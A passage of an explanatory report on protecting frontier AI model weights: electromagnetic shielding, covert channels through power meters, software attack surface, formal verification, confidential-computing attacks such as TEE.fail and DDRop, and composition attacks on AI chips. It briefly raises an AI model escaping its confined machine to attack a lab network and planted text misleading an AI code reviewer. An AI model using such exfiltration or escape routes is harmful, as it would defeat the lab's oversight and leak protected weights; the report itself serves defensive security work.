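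Low frequencies are harder to block. A room with a single metal wall might weaken a 1-gigahertz wave by 90 dB but a 15-kilohertz magnetic field by only 48 dB. Two separate walls might weaken that field by only about 84 dB. Guri and colleagues had earlier shown that malware can send data through metal enclosures using slow magnetic signals from a processor. The draft gives one figure for the whole frequency range, doesn't distinguish between electric and magnetic fields, and leaves open whether racks need the full 100 dB. A lab should settle these questions before it orders thousands of racks.

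Distance can replace some of the shielding. Test & Measurement Tips, a trade website, describes TEMPEST equipment levels that assume a listener is at least 20 or 100 metres away. A lab with a wide, guarded strip of land around the building can keep a van with an antenna at that distance. The land does not protect against a receiver hidden in a delivered server or a technician's tool bag, so RAND's weekly search for bugs matters here too.

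Chips can also make their signals less informative by changing the order of the multiplications or by mixing random numbers into them. Horvath and colleagues recommend both methods against an attacker whose probe is inside the shield. Mixing in random numbers slows the chip down, which a lab could tolerate more easily for a few operations on keys than for every calculation in a model.

### Power, water and heat in a full-size hall

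A shielded room for a few analysts needs only modest openings for power and air. But a single rack of recent AI chips can use more than 100 kilowatts, and nearly all of that energy must be removed as heat. Each cable or pipe that passes through the shield can carry signals out.

To let air through, engineers use panels of narrow metal tubes. Radio waves fade quickly inside a metal tube that is too narrow for their wavelength. An air-filled tube one centimetre wide blocks frequencies up to about 17 gigahertz, well above the draft's limit.

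Liquid cooling is harder to shield because radio waves have a much shorter wavelength in water. The same tube filled with water blocks only frequencies up to about 2 gigahertz, which is below the RTX 4090's signal. The water also absorbs some of the signal, so a long enough pipe may still block it. Builders can split the flow among narrower tubes, but these need stronger pumps and clog more easily. The pipes also need a good electrical connection to the shield where they pass through it, or the metal can carry currents outside.

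A filter can remove fast signals from a power line, but it can't hide slow changes in how much electricity the building uses. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta reported that its training cluster's power use could instantly swing by tens of megawatts when thousands of GPUs started or paused together. A spy at the power company could use such swings to tell when a training run begins, stops or crashes. This would reveal something about the lab's progress but nothing about individual weights, because the power meter measures the combined power use of thousands of chips.

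Malicious software could also use slow changes in power or heat as a covert channel. *BitWhisper* (2015) demonstrated this using heat between two neighbouring computers, and the table shows how slow it is. In a data centre, the greater risk may come from the sensors that measure the heat, because cooling and power systems constantly record temperatures and loads, and outside contractors often monitor them remotely.

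Meter readings sent outside the Red Zone are outgoing data and could carry a key. A meter that reports a 16-bit number every second could leak a 256-bit key in as little as 16 seconds. If it reports only an hourly average, leaking the same key would take at least 16 hours, and random variation in the load would make it slower. The lab could keep the detailed readings inside the Red Zone and send out only hourly averages, at almost no cost.

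### Is the shielding worth its price?

There are good reasons to doubt that a lab should spend heavily on shielding. The toolkits ESET reviewed crossed air gaps on USB drives, not by radio or sound. Most of the experiments on AI hardware needed a probe almost touching a small device, often with its heatsink removed. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, who attacked Google's Edge TPU, say that physical access to such devices allows attacks that are "not feasible in cloud or data center environments". A spy who can plant software in an enclave and hide a receiver nearby may also be able to bribe someone to carry a disk out instead.

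The US government doesn't shield everything either. Under a Defense Department checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), a certified specialist assesses the risk at sites where TEMPEST must be considered and recommends measures to match. GIAC calls certification for private companies extremely expensive and mentions a cheaper, somewhat less secure standard called ZONE. A lab might protect its weights better by spending the shielding money on guards or supplier checks.

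Gabrielson, in *Assessing the Need for Shielding at Secure Data Processing Facilities*, replies that requirements changed but the need for protection never disappeared. Gabrielson wrote as a security consultant and so was not neutral, but there are better arguments for the same conclusion. Someone who only listens for leaking signals leaves no trace on the network, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that states don't do this. RAND's experts, though divided, gave a top-priority operation roughly even odds of gaining something useful from side channels. The public attacks also became much more efficient between 2023 and 2026, and a state may be years ahead of them.

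A lab can't easily wait to see who is right, because shielding is less effective when it is added later. Shielding in new buildings typically reaches 100 dB or more, while shielding added to an existing building typically reaches about 60 dB, which lets through 10,000 times as much power. A lab that plans to open a hall in 2028 therefore has to decide on shielding before it pours the concrete.

A lab will also need help checking that its shielding works. The Council of the EU warned in 2012 that buyers of TEMPEST equipment often lack the knowledge or test facilities to check it and have to rely on the seller's word. A lab that certifies its own Red Zone would have the same problem.

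The case for shielding is strongest for the machines that create and store the lab's most important keys, because they fit in a small room, use little power and hold secrets that could leak in under a second. The case for shielding every rack is weaker, but the draft's design strengthens it by requiring each AI chip to store keys for encrypting its data and proving its identity. If every chip had different keys and changed its encryption keys often, a spy would gain little from listening to any one chip, and the lab might reasonably accept less than 100 dB of shielding around the racks.

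## Can the software around the weights be made small enough to trust?

Shielding does not stop an attacker who gets in through a software flaw. To run a model, a lab has to load its weights into the memory of AI chips, and it relies on a lot of software to load and use them. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a protection to hold. One serious flaw in it can be enough for an attacker, so a lab has good reason to keep it small.

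### What runs when a model answers a prompt

Firmware, the software stored on a device, starts the server, its network cards and each AI chip before any prompt arrives. Thiergart and colleagues point out that a chip's firmware implements all the chip's other security mechanisms, so an attacker who can change the firmware can turn them off. Once the firmware has started the machine, an operating system, usually Linux, takes control, and cluster-management software assigns the machine a job.

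When a prompt comes in, a serving framework such as vLLM groups it with other users' prompts and selects the calculations for the chip to run. vLLM relies on PyTorch, a general library for building AI models, which uses CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its chips. A driver passes the commands to the chip, which computes the next token. The cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted the code in a system of this kind in *Here is a GIFT*. The table gives their figures and the size of the full Linux source, which comes from Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026).

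| Layer | Lines of code | Can outsiders read the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | No published total | Mostly not |
| Linux | 43 million in full, about 1 million in a minimal version | Yes |
| NVIDIA's driver | 1.4 million | Partly |
| CUDA runtime and mathematical libraries | Unknown | Mostly not |
| vLLM and the libraries it needs | 3.6 million | Yes, apart from NVIDIA's components |
| Host system and cloud management | Over 30 million | Varies by provider |

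Even with a minimal Linux, the parts of known size come to about 36 million lines of code. Frontier labs run their own serving software and don't publish its size, so the table is only a rough guide to what they use. The closed parts are especially hard to review because labs don't have the source code. A lab has to analyse the machine code, which is much slower, or persuade NVIDIA to share the source code.

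The software also changes quickly. Developers made about 7,500 changes to vLLM in a year, or roughly 20 a day. A careful reviewer covering 200 lines an hour would need about ten working years to read vLLM and its libraries, and most of that code would have changed by then.

### Flaws found in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the cloud-security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets containers (packages that keep programs apart on a shared machine) use AI chips. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a malicious container could take full control of the machine it ran on. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. SecurityWeek reported that the biggest risk was in cloud services where customers run their own containers on shared hardware. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Wiz had also recently described a way around NVIDIA's fix for an earlier serious flaw in the same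 toolkit. Customers who had promptly installed that fix may therefore still have been exposed.

A month later, Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* described how an attacker with no login could combine three flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's software for serving models, to take over a server remotely. Wiz had told NVIDIA about the flaws in May and warned that an attack could lead to the theft of AI models, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*. NVIDIA fixed more than a dozen Triton flaws at once.

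More flaws followed in 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026), an official record from May, describes a way to bypass Triton's login checks that might let an attacker run code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47481* (2026) records another in July. NVIDIA's August updates fixed flaws in Triton and in the operating systems of network switches, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026).

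An attacker on the internet could not reach a server inside a Weight Enclave. But the outer SL5 Network has to send prompts to the enclave, so an intruder already on that network could use a flaw like those in Triton to get into the enclave. A flaw like the one in the Container Toolkit matters more on the outer network, where the draft standard lets AI models run unreviewed experiments in confined machines. A model or an intruder that escaped one of these machines could attack everything else on that network.

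### Why patching does not stop a state

A state with its own supply of zero-days can use flaws that nobody has reported and that therefore remain unpatched. These flaws often last a long time. A 2017 RAND study found a median of five years between an exploit developer's discovery of a zero-day and its discovery by an outsider.

Suppose a state holds 50 zero-days that affect a lab's software, and outsiders discover them at a steady rate, half of them within five years. About 44 would still work after one year and 33 after three, even if the lab installed every patch on the day it came out. The state would also be finding new ones, and it could afford to buy more. RAND gives market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million each, so 50 at the top price would cost $125 million, an eighth of the budget for a top-priority operation.

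Monitoring software has flaws too, and an attacker with many zero-days can use some of them against the monitor, so monitoring doesn't solve the problem. From SL4 up, RAND therefore doesn't trust software at the most critical points and wants hardware to enforce the rules there. It also wants the remaining critical code to be small enough for people to review thoroughly, often by hand.

### Removing, restricting and rewriting code

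The simplest remedy is to delete the code the enclave doesn't need, because attackers can't exploit flaws in code that has been removed. An AI server doesn't need most of the drivers in Linux, which only recently dropped one for a speech synthesiser from 1991. Removing the unneeded drivers takes skilled work.

A lab can also move code out of the trusted software. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes a design for small devices in which the AI library runs outside the trusted software. The design cut the trusted software from 34,865 lines to 1,523, and that size doesn't change when the developer changes the model or the library.

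Shi and colleagues tried something similar on full-size servers. They gave control of the AI chips to a 5,600-line monitor, which loads the weights, decrypts each user's data and launches only routines it has registered in advance. vLLM still schedules the work but handles user data only in encrypted form. Throughput fell by 4% to 10.7%, depending on the set-up. The researchers built the system to protect users from one another, but a lab could use the same division to keep millions of lines of serving code away from the weights. The monitor would still depend on an operating system and NVIDIA's driver, at least 2.4 million lines by the researchers' count, and on the closed-source parts of CUDA.

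This suits an enclave that only answers prompts, which runs the same few routines over and over. It suits research less well, because training and interpretability work use more software and change it more often. Both also need access to the weights. If a lab puts the same weights in a small, simple enclave and a large, complicated one, a thief will attack the complicated one.

The next step is the draft standard's rule that machines in an enclave run only reviewed and signed code. This prevents intruders from running their own programs, which rules out many ordinary attacks. But approved programs can still have flaws, and an attacker can often exploit them using only carefully chosen data.

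Shi and colleagues demonstrated another way around the rule. They used a known flaw in an older version of vLLM to change which stored data it gave to the chip. The chip ran only legitimate routines, yet when two test users, Alice and Bob, each introduced themselves, both got a reply addressed to Alice. The researchers had to run code in the serving framework to do this, which a strict signing rule might have prevented. But checking the chip's routines one by one would have found nothing wrong. Thiergart and colleagues ask labs to verify that nobody can combine approved operations to get secrets out, and they list as an open question whether this is feasible for work such as training.

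A lab can also rewrite code in a memory-safe language. Programs written in C, as most of Linux is, can accidentally read or overwrite memory they shouldn't, and attackers have long exploited such mistakes. Rust, a newer language, blocks most of these mistakes before the program runs. Shi and colleagues wrote their monitor in Rust.

Existing software is moving to Rust slowly. *Lines by C vs Rust* (daroc, 2026) counts 19.2 million lines of C and 89,286 of Rust in Linux 6.19, released in February 2026. The amount of Rust had more than doubled since the previous version, but mainly because developers had imported an existing library. Developers stopped calling Rust support experimental in the next version, according to *The first half of the 7.0 merge window* (Alden, 2026).

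Rewriting NVIDIA's software would not have removed all the flaws found in it. Wiz traced the Container Toolkit flaw to a misconfiguration, and login checks that attackers can bypass usually result from logic errors, which programmers can make in any language. A lab also can't rewrite NVIDIA's closed components and would have to replace them. Under the draft standard, labs are to develop their own versions of critical components if the supply-chain risk is unacceptable, and to keep the source code and tests needed to maintain them. Doing this for the software that drives an AI chip would be a very large project, though much easier with NVIDIA's help.

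### What it takes to prove a program correct

Formal verification can show that a program works in every possible case, rather than only in the cases someone tested. Engineers write a precise specification of what the program should do, then prove mathematically that the code always meets it. A separate program checks each step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, or minimal operating system core. It keeps programs apart, controls what each may use, and leaves almost everything else to ordinary programs outside it. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, a language close to machine code. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C, leaving out the assembly and the 1,200 lines that start the system. The handwritten proof is 200,000 lines long. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including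 research and building new tools.

The proof established that the C code always behaves as the specification describes, so the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation if the proof's assumptions hold. According to Lin's summary of the original work, the proof assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware, cache handling and start-up code are correct. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled machine code, so they no longer had to trust the compiler, and also proved security properties. They still had to assume that the hardware works correctly, so a malicious change to the chip could make the kernel unsafe even if the proof is correct.

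A proof also doesn't show that the specification is the right one. Trustworthy Systems acknowledges that a specification may leave something out or rest on assumptions that don't fit the user's situation. For example, a specification for an AI server might forbid it to send out the weights but not forbid it to leak a key through the timing of its answers.

At seL4's rate of about 350 lines per person-year, verifying vLLM and its libraries would take around 10,000 person-years. This is a rough estimate, because seL4's developers also had to invent their methods and designed the kernel to be easier to verify. They were also verifying a fairly stable program, whereas Linux was growing by about 400,000 lines every two months in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025). At that pace, Linux adds as much code as all of seL4 in less than a day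 and a half.

A lab doesn't need to formally verify all of its software. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* proposes using the seL4 kernel to get assurance about systems of around a million lines of code. If the kernel reliably keeps the components apart, engineers can limit their proofs to the few components that matter for a given property. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has funded work on a military drone built this way.

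In a Weight Enclave, the software at the boundary is the best candidate for verification. It reads incoming prompts, checks signatures and lets answers out. It could be a few thousand lines long and run on seL4, separated from the serving framework. At the rate seL4 was verified, 5,000 lines would take about 14 person-years, which a frontier lab could easily afford. An attacker who took over the framework through a malicious prompt could still reach the weights and try to hide them in answers. But the boundary software would keep working, and the outbound data cap would limit how much the attacker could send out.

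### What AI changes

AI models now find software flaws faster than developers can comfortably fix them. For several years, each new version of Linux fixed about 500 published vulnerabilities. That number rose to about 1,200 in version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 in version 7.2, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026). TechSpot (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, had helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in Linux and other major open-source projects.

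These counts exaggerate the danger. In a post to a security mailing list, Meissner (2026) quotes a message saying that the Linux team gives a vulnerability number to any bug fix it identifies, since almost any bug might be exploitable. Most of the new flaws are also low priority and often in old or obscure drivers, according to a Phoronix report quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). This supports the case for deleting unused drivers, since a lab could remove many of the flaws that way without waiting for a patch.

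The surge could reduce a state's advantage. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* describes Linux creator Linus Torvalds's complaint that AI tools produce a flood of duplicate reports. If different people with similar tools keep finding the same flaws, they are probably also finding some that states had kept secret. If a zero-day's median life fell from five years to six months, only 12 or 13 of the 50 in the earlier example would still work after a year, and probably none or one after three. But the duplicates may be mostly flaws that are easy to find, and a state can use AI to look for harder ones.

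Open-source code benefits most from this search because anyone can examine it. A state that has stolen the source of a closed driver could search it with AI, while most defenders cannot. A lab could reduce that disadvantage by negotiating access to the source and running its own best model on it. The lab could also search its enclave software before installing it, which is much more practical for a small, fixed set of programs than for 36 million lines of code.

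Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers. In the summary of a June 2026 talk, Clinton (2026) predicts that software will stop shipping with security bugs in two to five years, because developers will check every change with a model as capable as Mythos. Anthropic sells such models, so it has an interest in this forecast. Clinton adds that the advantage depends on keeping the model's weights safe and would reverse "overnight" if they leaked. On this timeline, a lab aiming for SL5 by 2028 may have to protect those weights with software that still has security bugs.

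AI could help more by writing proofs. Models already write long computer-checked proofs in mathematics, and the same skill could make software much less work to verify. The lab wouldn't need to trust the model, because the proof checker would reject any wrong step. If a model reviewed the code instead, an attacker could mislead it with text planted in the code, as Thiergart and colleagues mention. If AI cut the effort of verification a hundredfold, the 10,000 person-years for vLLM and its libraries would fall to 100, and a model could update the proof after every code change.

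People would still have to check the specification, and large, messy programs rarely have one. Formal verification of security properties also remains a goal rather than normal practice at AI companies. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what mattered most for AI security. Research on AI that writes more secure code came fifth, and establishing formal verification came ninth. One of the researchers co-founded a company that could benefit from work on formal verification.

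### How fast should an isolated network patch?

Fixing flaws quickly also carries risks. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many computers by hand. As AI finds more flaws, organisations have to install more updates in less time, and any of them could cause a similar failure.

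Operators of an isolated network have more reason to patch slowly. Staff have to test and sign each update, and each one could bring in malicious code. If an update breaks a system, an outside supplier can't log in to repair it.

But delaying patches lets published flaws accumulate, and an attacker can use those without a stock of secret ones. At the current rate, a lab that updated Linux every six months would be missing fixes for more than 5,000 flaws by the end of each period. If one in a thousand could help an intruder, the lab would be exposed to about five useful flaws. A minimal Linux would contain perhaps a few hundred of the 5,000, of which fewer than one on average would be useful. A lab with a small trusted computing base can therefore take longer over each patch more safely.

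The lab can also patch some software sooner than the rest. Flaws in the software at the enclave's boundary are the most urgent, because an intruder on the outer network can reach that software directly. The lab could test those patches within a day or two on a copy of the enclave that holds a harmless model, and shut the boundary in the meantime if the flaw is serious. RAND's benchmark supports shutting it, since at SL5 it puts security well ahead of keeping systems available. Less exposed software could wait for a scheduled update, with more time for testing.

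## Can AI chips protect weights from the machines and people around them?

Even a small, promptly patched set of software may contain a flaw that only a state knows about. The draft SL5 standard therefore calls for AI chips to protect the weights. The weights should reach the chip encrypted, and only the chip should be able to decrypt them. The host, the ordinary computer that sends work to the chip, would then handle only encrypted weights, so an intruder on the host could not read them.

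This is a strict form of confidential computing. Cloud companies already sell a looser form to customers who want to keep their data secret from the cloud company. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it the fourth most important priority in AI security. OpenAI has called for extending such protection to AI chips, and Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies it for the highest-risk models. Most work so far covers models that answer prompts, though training involves equally sensitive material.

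### From the factory key to the decrypted weights

The protection begins with a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip to identify it, stored in a separate secure element that the host cannot read. This hardware is the root of trust because every later step relies on it and nothing inside the chip can check it. Someone who altered it at the factory could bypass all the later steps.

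When the chip starts, a process called secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and blocks anything unsigned. It also records a cryptographic fingerprint of what the chip loads.

The chip then must prove its state to the lab, a step called attestation. The lab's key server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number together with its fingerprints, using a key tied to its factory identity. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those the lab has approved. Because the number is new each time, an intruder can't reuse an old reply. The server releases the key that unlocks the weights only if both checks pass.

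Next, the chip blocks the host from accessing the memory where the weights will go, and only then decrypts them. Thiergart and colleagues require the chip to finish encrypting any data it exports before the host can access that memory again. They also require the chip to control the block, because an intruder on the host could switch it off if host software controlled it.

A large model runs on many chips that constantly exchange results. The chips therefore have to verify one another without relying on the host, and encrypt everything they send over the cables between them.

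The weights have to be readable inside the chip because computing on encrypted numbers is far too slow for a large model. The draft therefore calls for tamper protection wherever readable data exist, including the computing cores and the memory. If its sensors detect someone opening it, the chip may erase the data. Labs would test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

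### What current chips do

NVIDIA's chips already perform several of these steps. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a common arrangement. The host's Intel processor uses a protected mode called TDX to create a virtual machine whose memory the host's own operating system cannot read. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its links to the processor and to other GPUs. It releases its session keys only after signed reports from both the processor and the GPU have been checked.

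This falls short of the draft because, according to Thiergart and colleagues, the Blackwell GPU relies on the processor's protected mode to isolate memory and verify code. A state that can break Intel's protection may therefore be able to get the weights without breaking NVIDIA's.

The host also keeps some control over how the GPUs communicate. On servers with NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell chip, the host runs the switches that connect the GPUs, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026). Encryption should stop a hostile host from reading the traffic, but the host could presumably still disrupt it.

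The weights are also less protected in the GPU's memory than on the links. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that Hopper and Blackwell chips control which programs can read this memory but do not encrypt it. The chip reads the weights for every token it computes, so encrypting them in memory would slow it down too much. The paper instead proposes disguising how the weights are laid out. The memory is in the same package as the GPU, so it would be harder for a spy to tap than a CPU's plug-in memory modules.

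Confidential mode slows a GPU only slightly when the GPU spends most of its time computing. *The Serialized Bridge* cites tests on Hopper in which compute-heavy work ran at close to normal speed, while work that moved a lot of data between host and GPU slowed down. Confidential mode should work well for answering prompts in a Weight Enclave, since the weights stay on the chip and the prompts are small.

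NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors, VentureBeat reported. It is now in production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. NVIDIA makes both kinds of chip, so the system avoids the known flaws in Intel's and AMD's protected modes. But the protected area still includes the processors, and a lab would depend on NVIDIA alone for the security of both kinds of chip.

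AMD's equivalent of TDX, SEV-SNP, also protects virtual machines on the processor. Gekker and colleagues list AMD's MI300 accelerator with SEV-SNP among the hardware that projects can use today. In November 2025, Google announced that its Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models on Google's own TPU chips inside protected enclaves. The service is meant to keep users' data secret from Google, which is a different task from protecting Google's weights from spies.

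Vendors of commercial products generally don't claim to protect against someone with physical access to the hardware. Research designs often exclude physical attacks too. For example, *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting to the properties of large models, treats tapping memory and physically swapping GPUs as out of scope.

### Cheap attacks on expensive servers

Academics have shown how much this exception matters. The table lists four attacks that need physical access and two that need only software.

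| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Limited access to an older server's motherboard | Under €50 | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access to an older Intel server | Under $1,000 | A key used for attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers, and signing keys from a protected AMD machine |
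| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit and control of the host's software | $159 in parts | Protected memory on Intel TDX, and forged attestation |
| Mior (2026) | Control of the host's software | None | Protected memory on AMD servers, and forged attestation |
| Skyfall (2026) | Control of the host's software | None | Data from protected AMD virtual machines |

The low prices refute the old defence that attacking these products takes expensive equipment. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts. A top-priority operation could afford either, so for SL5 the short time on site matters more than the price. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) say in *DDRop*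 that someone can install their device in minutes and then carry out the rest of the attack through software.

After TEE.fail, one of the 2025 physical attacks, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD planned no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a software update could not change the memory encryption in existing processors. A lab would therefore have to replace those processors to remove the weakness. Intel's earlier memory encryption for PCs was stronger but covered only 512 megabytes, and Intel gave up some of that strength to cover a terabyte on servers.

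Changing settings or moving to newer products helps only partly. TDX has an optional stronger mode. De Meulemeester and colleagues say it would stop an attacker from tampering with someone else's virtual machine, but not from forging attestation for the attacker's own. Intel plans to drop SGX, the older protection that WireTap broke, in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. But TEE.fail and DDRop both broke TDX.

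The vendors reasonably argue that cloud companies guard their buildings, and that it is hard for an attacker to both reach the server and control its software. But customers buy confidential computing largely to avoid having to trust the company that runs the building. A state can also get physical access through technicians, tampering during delivery or a legal order, three routes that De Meulemeester and colleagues point out.

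A lab can protect its chips more easily in a Weight Enclave than in a public cloud, because it controls the building and lets nobody in alone. Checking the servers is still a lot of work. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, eight to a server, and inspects each server once a week, as RAND recommends for devices on the isolated network. At ten minutes a server, the inspections take about 2,100 hours a week, which is full-time work for 52 inspectors, or twice as many if they work in pairs. Each inspection also gives a corrupt inspector a chance to install something. Sensors that detect when someone opens a case would be more practical, as long as that person can't disable them.

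Missing one device might be enough to expose a whole model, because an eight-chip B300 server has about two terabytes of GPU memory and can hold a complete one-terabyte model.

### What forged attestation would give a thief

None of the four physical attacks read the weights directly from a GPU's memory. The forged attestation is more worrying, because a lab's key server uses attestation to decide which machines may have the weights. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer while their own workload ran unprotected. A key server that accepted such a report would release the weights to a machine that a spy could read freely.

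Attestation can also mislead without a stolen key, because it proves what software a machine runs but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the proof to a connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting data to a compromised machine. The flaw affected a system that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

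Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. A lab can do this more easily than a cloud customer because it can record each machine's identity at installation. A list of these identities would exclude keys stolen from servers elsewhere, but not a key stolen from one of the lab's own servers. The lab should therefore also give the weights only to machines on the enclave's internal network.

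The software attacks undermine confidential computing even without physical access to the hardware. XCA's *Mior* (2026) shows that someone who controls an AMD host can read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine and produce valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes a separate flaw, which AMD has registered as a vulnerability, that exposes data from such machines. Protected modes exist to withstand a hostile host, so both attacks defeat their main purpose. Updates can often fix or limit these flaws, unlike the physical ones, but only after someone reports them. This is a good reason to want a chip that doesn't depend on the host's processor.

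### When every step is allowed

Even a chip that ran only signed code could leak the weights if an intruder chose the order in which the code ran. This is a composition attack, in which individually harmless operations reveal a secret in combination. For example, a model has to multiply its weights by numbers derived from a prompt and send out its answers. If an intruder picks the right numbers, the product is a copy of some of the weights. If the intruder can also have that product sent out as an answer, those weights leave the chip even though every operation had a valid signature.

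A lab can't test every sequence of permitted operations, because 50 operations allow almost 100 million billion sequences of ten. It has to approve the few sequences it needs and forbid all others.

One defence against composition attacks is for the chip's firmware to check that tasks run in the approved order. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's AI chips that does this. It also keeps the host's processor out of the trusted computing base and lets the chip control its own memory. As of March 2026, commercial products had no defence against these attacks.

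The firmware would also have to check where each operation reads its data and where it puts the result, not just the order of operations. Shi and colleagues got two test users the same reply by having the host change which stored data the chip's legitimate routines used. These checks are manageable for a model answering prompts, which repeats much the same steps for every token, but much harder for research, where people keep inventing new sequences.

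The alternative is to merge many operations into one program, called a fused kernel, and verify that it can't leak secrets alone or in combination with others. The host can then start the program but can't insert anything between its steps. A lab could do this without waiting for a chip company to change its firmware. But engineers would have to write larger programs and verify them again after each change, and a model spread over many chips would still need several programs that pass data to one another.

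Neither method suits interpretability research well. Researchers in this field study what happens inside a model, so a rule that lets out only finished answers would prevent much of their work. They could examine the model inside the enclave, but the lab would still have to decide which results may leave.

### A device that holds the weights and only answers

Gekker and colleagues propose going further with a secure weight module, which develops RAND's idea of a sealed device that runs the model but cannot output its weights. Today's confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions for an intruder to misuse.

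A builder could put an existing GPU in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The GPU would keep its speed, but it is far more complicated than the chips in the security modules that protect keys today. It also gives off a kilowatt or more of heat, which the enclosure must let out without creating an opening for a probe.

Gekker and colleagues suggest a chip that can only run models. It would keep the weights in a write-once store, separate from the memory for prompts and answers, with fixed connections that cannot carry weights across. An independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything else. Such a chip should be easier to verify formally than a GPU, but it might become useless if AI model designs changed. A store that was literally write-once would also tie each chip to one model, so a practical version would probably need a way to erase everything and reload.

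They suggest aiming for a speed loss below 10%. A lab that lost 10% would need about 11% more modules for the same output, which it could probably accept for its most sensitive model. They expect the chip's design to limit speed more than the security features do, though nobody has built one to test this.

The tamper response would need careful tuning to limit false alarms. If a lab had 10,000 modules and each gave one false alarm in ten years, about three a day would erase their weights. Staff would have to reload the weights from a protected copy, and each reload would give a thief another chance to reach that copy. Firmware updates also complicate attestation, because they change the fingerprints it relies on. With today's products, the chip company usually holds the keys, which may not be acceptable for weights that a state wants to steal.

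The narrow interface would not by itself prevent distillation. The module could make distillation harder by returning only the most likely tokens, hiding the model's reasoning, adding noise or monitoring requests for suspicious patterns. Gekker and colleagues say that cryptographers spent decades making the operations of existing security modules provably safe, and that no comparable research exists for AI models.

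AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal AI Edge chips in November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, but these are small chips for embedded equipment, not for running frontier models. Gekker and colleagues cite companies' estimates that protection against a leading state would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they consider the complete module several years from production. Their experts ranked it eighth in importance but left it out of the ten most cost-effective priorities.

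A finished module would protect a model's weights only while the model answers prompts. The lab would still have to create the weights on a training cluster, where thousands of chips continually read and change them, and the module would not be worth its cost until that cluster had strong protection.

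## Can anyone know that the hardware was not altered before delivery?

A lab can guard its chips once they arrive, but many people have handled them by then, and a change made at the factory can defeat all of a chip's own protections. Engineers call a malicious change of this kind a hardware Trojan, and no software update can remove it.

### The journey of a GPU server

Nvidia, like most chip companies, designs its chips but does not make them. It sends the layout as files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Its main foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, turns the layout into masks, the stencils for printing circuits on silicon. The finished chip then goes into a package with stacks of fast memory. Other companies mount the packages on circuit boards, add processors, network cards and power supplies, and ship the server.

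| Stage | Who usually does it, and where | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, in the United States, Israel, India and elsewhere | The design itself |
| Fabrication | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, with some production in Arizona | Layout files, masks or the manufacturing process |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea; Micron, a US firm with large plants in Asia | The control chip under each memory stack |
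| Packaging | TSMC and its partners, mostly in Taiwan | A chip inside the package |
| Boards and servers | Firms such as Foxconn and Quanta, in Taiwan, China, Mexico and the United States | A component, or the software stored on it |
| Shipping | Airlines, warehouses and freight companies in several countries | The finished server |

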